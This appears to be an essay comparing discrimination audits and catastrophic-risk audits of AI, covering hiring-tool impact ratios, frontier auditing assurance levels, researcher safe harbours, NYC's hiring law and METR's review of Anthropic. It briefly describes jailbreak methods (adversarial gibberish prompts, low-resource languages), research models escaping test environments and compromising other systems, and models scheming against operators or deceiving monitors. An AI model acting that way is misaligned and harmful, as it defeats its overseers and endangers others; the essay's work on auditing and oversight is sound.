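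*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by one of MIRI's technical governance researchers that gives the author's own views, also welcomes compulsory evaluation. It calls the bill a "great first step". The bill would make developers give the US Department of Energy detailed information about advanced systems before deploying them. The author mainly regrets that companies wouldn't have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

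A ban also needs inspectors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to halt dangerous advances, with verification so that countries can trust each other's compliance. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now runs an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss levels of assurance ranging from basic transparency to verification strong enough for a treaty. Brundage also wants auditors to examine the whole company, not just one model at a time, which would let them look at security and internal use. This helps with the problem of testing too late, but it doesn't reveal a very capable model's goals.

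The uncertifiability objection therefore counts heavily against treating a passed audit as permission to go ahead. It has much less force against audits that can be used to stop a company but never to clear it. Most reformists would probably find that rule too strict, since a developer could never finish proving its case. They would rather accept some risk and improve the auditors. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, agree that current approaches can be actively harmful, but propose boards to set credible standards.

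Some of the dispute is about politics more than testing. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* suggests that even a weak standards body could help by settling in advance who would oversee companies under a stronger law. The ControlAI adviser instead expects evaluations to use up the money and attention a stronger law needs. The reader who made the drug comparison was sympathetic to a pause but thought it unlikely, and preferred to lay the groundwork for a strong regulator.

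### Separate rules for separate harms

Some people in AI ethics support audits but oppose a joint programme, because they expect it would end up spending its money on catastrophic risk and using "safe" to mean "unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised this worry in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

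The definition of safety has legal consequences. Tech Policy Press contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue and called for independent audits, with SB 1047, a later California bill that based its idea of safety on catastrophic risk. A company could comply with a law like SB 1047 without anyone checking whether its products discriminate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, even though the simplest meaning of "AI safety" would cover any harm.

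Recent federal policy has given the ethics camp more reason to worry. The Trump administration rolled back its predecessor's AI oversight rules in January 2025, then announced in 2026 that it would test frontier models before their release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) says oversight is long overdue but objects to testing only a few models, once, in a laboratory. Such testing might never cover the software a welfare office uses to flag suspected fraud.

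Separate rules would offer some protection. Discrimination law already has definitions, courts and people who can show that they were harmed, and a merged audit might replace all of this with one item in a list of risks. But many of the writers who raise this concern don't ask for separate rules. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* calls for a "sociotechnical" approach to safety, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it. Lazar also helped to organise a meeting of the two camps at Stanford in November 2023 (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Kasirzadeh's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) argues for a broader safety mandate because the focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's brittle systems. All of them want to broaden the shared audits and standards, with separate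 rules as a fallback.

Some people in AI safety have the opposite fear, that a standard covering everything will be too vague to stop anything. AI Now's account of the Digital Services Act supports them: a duty to look for every systemic risk left auditors free to choose which ones to examine. In the United States, a standard that combines rules about discrimination with rules against helping terrorists make weapons could also be dropped when the government changes, because the discrimination rules are more likely to divide the parties.

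MIRI's post on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows the appeal of a narrow remit. It praises the bill for concentrating on loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that scheme against their operators. But it doesn't object to covering other harms, and the bill's sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, described the programme much more broadly. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, says the programme would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The wide remit evidently didn't deter these two senators from sponsoring the bill, though passing it would be much harder.

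Audits with a narrow remit can also harm the camp whose concerns they leave out. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would require independent audits of catastrophic risk and block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. Transformer notes that this could override some state bills on child safety without an adequate federal replacement. Many safety groups opposed the draft, so evidently not all of them were willing to accept the block on state laws in exchange for audits. But the episode shows why an ethics campaigner might prefer to take part when safety reformers negotiate.

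Reformers who favour a shared instrument can point to the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which finds significant overlap in what the camps want from AI. As a compromise, they could share the rules on access and records but give each kind of harm its own tests and budget. Protected budgets would make it harder for either camp to absorb the other's share. But the reformers would have to agree on the size of each share, an argument they could avoid with separate rules.

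### Four questions for the evidence

These critics and the reformists part on four questions:

- **Can one instrument serve both concerns?** Someone who wants separate rules expects a joint audit to do at least one job badly. Abolitionists in AI safety add that an audit might measure discrimination well and still be unable to rule out a catastrophe.
- **Does it change conduct?** AI Now expects companies to absorb the cost and carry on. Products that companies withdraw, redesign or delay because of an audit would be evidence against this, and New York City's hiring-audit law is an early test.
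- **Who controls its content?** Reformists think public standards and better access can make auditors independent. Their critics expect the companies, which have the money and the information, to shape what auditors look for.
- **Does the alliance last?** Reformists hope that a modest audit law will keep the camps working together and lead to stronger laws. Abolitionists expect it to satisfy legislators and leave campaigners with nothing to rally around.

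## Can one audit examine both discrimination and catastrophic risk?

An auditor checking a hiring tool for discrimination mostly does arithmetic on the tool's past decisions, while one checking a frontier developer for catastrophic risk may spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and trying to make models misbehave. The tests have so little in common that a joint audit makes sense only if the auditors can share other things, such as access to the company and protection from lawsuits.

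### Auditing a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. The auditor counts how many people in each group applied and how many the software selected. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants the software selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate.

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The customary threshold is 0.8, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The software would have to select 40 women to reach it. A ratio below 0.8 needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires what the software measures.

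The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If the software had selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but luck alone would produce a gap that large about half the time even if the software treated everyone alike. With 100 people in each group, luck would produce the 20-point gap only about once in 200 audits. Auditors run into this problem when they look at narrower groups, such as Black women over 40, because those groups have fewer people.

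A product can also have a good ratio without working well. Software that picked applicants at random, for example, would usually pass. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that critics accused HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, of promoting its work on fairness while diverting attention from harder questions, including whether the product is valid. They also cite Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group while facing legal action over how it had obtained its photographs.

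Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the bias.

Still, the question is narrow and the harm shows up in records the employer already has. Raji and colleagues, like the AI Now Institute, favour narrow legal questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act.

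### Auditing a frontier developer

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for the other kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work at Brundage's institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In their plan, the auditor checks whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

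The plan covers four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse**, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, from deleting important files to escaping human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of a model or of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on AI or AI encouraging self-harm.

Discrimination isn't on the list. The paper's glossary mentions "biased outputs" as a form of unintended behaviour, but only where they could cause large-scale harm. Brundage and colleagues also leave out companies that only use somebody else's model, probably including many vendors of hiring software, and expect other, sector-specific checks to cover them.

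The audit covers the whole company because the model that the public uses may not be the riskiest one. A company could have a well-behaved chatbot and an internal research model with far more freedom to act. Or it could have excellent safeguards on its public product but poor security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Auditors therefore need to examine the models, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.

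An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would first test a version without safeguards, because the public version might refuse questions that the model could answer. Next, the auditor would attack the public version's safeguards, repeat some of the company's own tests, and read the records of the decision to release the model. The auditor could also interview staff to learn whether they followed the official procedure, and check computing records for training runs that the company hadn't mentioned.

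How much of this happens depends on the AI Assurance Level (AAL), a term from Brundage and colleagues. At lower levels, auditors accept more of the company's claims without checking them. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
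| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; safety documents; incident and computing records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
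| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to convince a rival government that a company is keeping to an agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

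Much of this was still a plan when they published it in January 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and they counted that review among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

### Measuring a gap and ruling out a disaster

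The hiring auditor compares two rates that are both large enough to measure. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures hopes to find none, but can learn surprisingly little from that result.

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a dangerous task 300 times, and it refuses every time. Call the true probability of failure on each attempt *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 5%:

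(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate could be much lower, but the trials can't show that. If people made 100,000 such requests in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

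Computers can send three million prompts, but it is harder to meet the formula's assumption that trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request may amount to little more than one trial. Real attackers search until a prompt works, then reuse and share it, so their prompts aren't random either. Casper and colleagues describe algorithms that use a model's inner workings to construct prompts that look like gibberish to people but defeat its safeguards. A human tester would almost never find one by chance. More generally, Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

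A 1% failure rate doesn't translate into a 1% chance of catastrophe, because somebody also has to want to make a weapon, get advice from the model that is good enough to matter, and have the materials and skill. To interpret the failure rate, the auditor needs a theory of how the harm would happen, often developed with help from biologists or security specialists. A hiring auditor can skip this step because when biased software rejects a woman, she has already lost the interview.

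This division between kinds of statistics only roughly matches the division between the camps. Hiring software might fail only for people with an unusual speech impairment, and an auditor could easily test it on hundreds of applicants without including anyone who has one. Safety researchers compare ordinary rates when they check whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help than without it. But there are no past cases to count for the worst outcomes that the safety camp worries about, so its audits depend much more on access to what is inside the company.

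### Access beyond questions and answers

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything in the model and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details, and internal test results.

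Ethics and safety reformers could both use deeper access to AI systems. An auditor who can retrain a model on a few examples may bring back a dangerous ability that the developer thought it had removed. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training judgments has a clue about which social biases to look for. Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets have already found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse.

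White-box access can also give better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only try many conversations and look for signs of tailoring. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. In principle, an auditor could run the same check for an applicant's race. The methods are still imperfect, and successfully predicting race would be ambiguous evidence, since a model might represent an applicant's race without basing its decision on it.

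Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than giving people its source code, and named input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they accept that deeper access increases the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, they suggest interfaces that let auditors run tests without copying the model, secure rooms at the company's offices, and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

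*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends the simpler method, black-box access. It argues that this is the minimum access for an informative audit, and that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two titles suggest, since neither paper recommends giving auditors less than black-box access and both leave room for more where the stakes are higher.

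The hiring auditor often needs only black-box access and good records of outcomes. Outsiders may not need the company's consent, because they can send in applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. Several of the best-known findings about discrimination came from uninvited investigators. Raji and colleagues mention repeated audits that found Facebook was still discriminating in its job and housing advertisements after it had said otherwise.

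Outsiders can't independently audit a model that the company hasn't released. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. An auditor looking for catastrophic risk therefore needs the company's permission or a legal right of access.

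### Who audits the auditors

Access is of little use if the auditor is incompetent or wants to please the company. Raji and colleagues compared 13 kinds of audit and inspection in other fields, from nursing homes to organic food, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. By contrast, HireVue commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

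They also found good reasons to train auditors. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. AI auditors have fewer settled rules than food inspectors, so they would probably disagree at least as often. But very detailed rules can backfire, because auditors may tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

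Raji and colleagues suggested an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This board could set standards for AI audits, decide what access auditors get, and discipline those who break the rules. Manheim and colleagues, who write from the safety side, later made their own case for audit standards boards. Four years after Raji's proposal, Brundage and colleagues, also from the safety side, proposed a board much like Raji's, with the power to revoke an auditor's credentials. They want many of its members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

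People concerned with discrimination and people concerned with catastrophe have separately reached the same institutional design. This is good evidence that the design meets a shared need, but weaker evidence that the two groups cooperate. *Outsider Oversight* has four authors, who worked at Berkeley and Stanford, and none listed a safety organisation as an affiliation. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, many of whom work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the 48 lists an affiliation with the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society or AlgorithmWatch.

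The proposals also differ on who should count as an auditor. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, partly because academics and companies may not ask the questions that matter to the people a system affects. Brundage and colleagues also want a large and varied supply of auditors and would let civil society experts join a team, but they expect lead auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. A tenants' group that has spent years documenting biased screening software might struggle to meet that standard. If the two camps shared a board, they would have to resolve this difference before accrediting anyone.

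### Legal protection for researchers

A different problem for uninvited auditors is that the company may ban or sue them. Among the cases Raji and colleagues list, New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram made legal threats against AlgorithmWatch. Researchers who test generative AI have similar worries, whether they are looking for racist output or instructions for making a weapon, because companies' terms of service forbid many of the prompts they need.

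In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue people for research done in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A company could still take action against someone who only pretended to be a researcher.

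The researchers describe how fear of suspension distorts research. Some people choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share their findings only with friends. Others suspect that knowing someone at OpenAI helps when applying for its access programmes. These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

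The safe-harbour project came closer to a joint effort than the plans for oversight boards did. Its paper had 23 authors, including specialists in security, privacy, law and the testing of language models. One of them, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which collects information about flaws in AI. ARVA backed the accompanying open letter, citing work by the Algorithmic Justice League, the group Joy Buolamwini founded, on rewards for finding algorithmic harms. The paper lists dangers ranging from bias and hate speech to weapons of mass destruction. The reading list in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which announced the letter, includes both a study of the algorithm-auditing profession and a well-known safety paper on regulating frontier AI.

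More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed the letter by the time the Federation of American Scientists took up the proposal. But none of the paper's authors listed an affiliation with an organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk. They were mostly university researchers whose work doesn't clearly belong to either AI ethics or AI safety, which may have made the letter easier for both groups to support.

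After seeing an early draft of the letter, OpenAI extended its existing protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". However, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that almost a year later, no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Brundage and colleagues have since also asked governments and developers for safe harbours, with conditions to ensure that the developer or the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

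### Reporting what auditors find

A researcher who finds a security flaw in ordinary software can usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. AI has no procedure this well established for reporting flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop on the problem, where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. He also pointed out that a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it, and that it isn't clear whom a researcher should warn. If several hiring tools run on the same biased model, their vendors may all have the same problem without knowing it.

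Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure" meant to cover ethical problems as well as safety ones. Developers would describe more fully what their models should do, so that researchers could show when a model falls short. Software would check some of the reports, and an adjudication process would handle disputes. Another speaker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, wanted the law to cover both kinds of problem too, since existing protections for security testing don't clearly apply to someone looking for bias or discrimination.

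A reporting office is perhaps the easiest piece of infrastructure for the two camps to share, but they would need different rules about publication. If a researcher shows that a model gives worse job references to people with Arabic names, publishing the prompts lets other people check the result. But publishing a prompt that produces instructions for making a pathogen could get people killed. The same office could receive both findings, as long as someone there could tell which ones to withhold.

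The workshop's speakers show who was building this infrastructure. Deborah Raji called for better audits and a ban on some uses of AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing group Humane Intelligence, gave the keynote. The other speakers came mainly from AI companies and cybersecurity, and none represented an organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity supplied the model for both safe harbours and flaw disclosure, and it is useful common ground because neither camp has to adopt the other's ideas to use it. Some difficulties with language remain, though. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, noted that people in cybersecurity tend to talk about "security" where AI researchers talk about "safety".

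Casper and colleagues' paper also linked the two camps. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they published it at the ethics camp's Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency conference. They relied on earlier work by Raji and others about the limits of audits. Several of the same people worked on later projects. Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the safe-harbour paper, both helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. A few individuals have evidently kept up the exchange between the two camps, but that is far from an alliance between organisations.

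### One inspection, several specialists

The camps could share most of the arrangements that support an audit: secure access to the company, rules about auditors' independence, accreditation, legal protection, record-keeping and a place to report flaws. They could share much less of the testing. Each side needs its own theory of how harm happens, its own test cases and statistics, and its own definition of failure. Most of the testers would also be different, because an expert in employment law can judge whether a hiring test is lawful but not whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, which takes a virologist.

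Brundage and colleagues describe an audit structure that could cover both discrimination and catastrophic risk. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and brings in specialists for particular parts. Adding a team to examine discrimination would be simple in principle. But the areas Brundage and colleagues suggest for specialist credentials are capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Unless somebody adds discrimination to the list and pays for the work, auditors in the new profession will have no particular reason to learn about it.

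Both camps would want to run a few of the same tests. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that people could get around models' safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Auditors testing a filter against dangerous biology questions in English and Swahili should check how often it lets a dangerous question through in each language, and how often it blocks a student's harmless one. If the filter allows 95 of 100 harmless questions in English and 57 of 100 in Swahili, the impact ratio is 57 ÷ 95 = 0.6, the same as for the women applying for jobs. A safety team working alone might make the filter stricter in Swahili to stop dangerous questions from getting through, which would make the ratio worse.

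Even then, the auditors shouldn't combine their findings into one grade. They might have high confidence in a company's record on discrimination, because they can count thousands of decisions, but very little confidence about loss of control. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance. A joint audit would need to state these separately for each kind of harm, so that nobody could use a good result on hiring to suggest that a model is safe to release, or a good safety result to suggest that its hiring decisions are fair.

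## Do audits and impact assessments change what organisations do?

The clearest case of an audit changing what companies do involves face analysis software. After researchers named three companies whose products often misjudged darker-skinned women, all three cut their error rates. New York City's law on hiring software has achieved much less, largely because employers decide whether it applies to them. Frontier developers now tell outsiders more about catastrophic risk than they used to, but there is little evidence so far that an outside evaluator's findings have led them to delay or withhold a model.

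### How an impact assessment runs

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether to approve a visa. Most of its roughly one hundred questions concern risk, including whether the decision will affect someone's liberty, health or income, whether officials could reverse it, and whether the system uses personal data. The rest concern precautions, such as testing the data for bias or giving people a way to appeal.

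The answers about risk produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, that places the system at one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions gets 15% taken off its risk score. This deduction would move a system that scored 55% from Level III to Level II, where the software can make the final decision alone. At Levels III and IV, a person must make it. The department answers the questions itself, so it has a motive to rate its precautions generously, but it must publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

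The EU AI Act's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, has no score. For certain high-risk systems, it applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. Before first using a system, the organisation has to describe what it will use the system for, how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

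The organisation then sends the results to a national regulator, but doesn't need the regulator's approval to go ahead. Article 27 is too new to have a track record.

Frontier developers' reports on catastrophic risk have much the same form. The company describes how its systems could do harm, what it has done to prevent this, and how much risk remains. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misaligned models sets out a threat model, makes eight numbered claims about why the risk is acceptable, lists limitations, and gives an overall assessment. Claude, the company's own AI, also reviews the assessment in that section.

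The harms and the readers are different, though. A Canadian department has to consider identifiable people, such as visa applicants, who might read the assessment and challenge a refusal. Anthropic's report concerns catastrophes that haven't happened, so nobody can bring a complaint about them. An outside evaluator sees a private version of the report, while everyone else outside the company gets a redacted one.

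The two kinds of document also differ in who decides what counts as serious. Canada's government sets the levels that its departments must use. Anthropic sets its own thresholds. Between its previous risk report and the August one, it revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

*Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face analysis software, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and added two companies that the first study hadn't named. The error rates below are for darker-skinned women.

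| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This wasn't an experiment, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to them. But Amazon and Kairos were still making about as many mistakes in 2018 as the named companies had made a year earlier. General progress in the technology doesn't easily explain that, so the publicity probably accounts for much of the named companies' improvement.

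Conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers could test the products without the companies' permission, journalists could compare the companies' scores, and engineers could improve those scores without the companies giving up any customers. An audit that threatens a company's main source of income is likely to meet more resistance.

Better accuracy also didn't settle whether police should use face recognition, the question abolitionists care about most. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling it to police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The audits gave campaigners evidence, but the protests are more likely to have been the immediate cause of the limits.

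### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its software has an impact ratio of 0.4.

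Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

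These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different obligations. An employer without a posted audit might not use hiring software, might think the law doesn't cover its use, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

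The sample is also limited because it came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. Companies that recruit warehouse workers or shop assistants may use software more.

The audits that employers posted looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down an audit that showed poor results in two categories.

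A lawyer could reasonably advise an employer to stay silent. The fine runs from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The law therefore gives employers with the worst software the strongest reason not to publish.

The audits also have gaps. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work at the auditing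 firm Eticas, describe the required tests as a minimum. They list the reliability of the data and the groups it covers among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

There is a little evidence that the law changed employers' behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses hiring software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need these tools. Applicants may not gain from this, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires audits of recruiters.

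Weak enforcement made things worse. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants who aren't told that software rejected them have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

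So at least some of the silence the students met was probably illegal, and a more careful regulator could have detected it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the Comptroller also criticised how the department recorded complaints and reviewed audits, and that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

Canada has a similar gap between the systems in use and the assessments on file. By 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario had listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools don't make administrative decisions or are older than the requirement, so the compliance rate is unknown there too. Both governments could fix this cheaply by requiring organisations to register every system, including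 those they consider exempt, and to explain any exemption.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR deeper access to its work than most AI companies have given any evaluator, so its record is a good place to look for the effects of audits on a frontier developer. The company's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. The threshold matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model before its successor arrives.

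In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

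In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than the doubling that the threshold requires. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

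METR's criticism was limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't.

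METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger study. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

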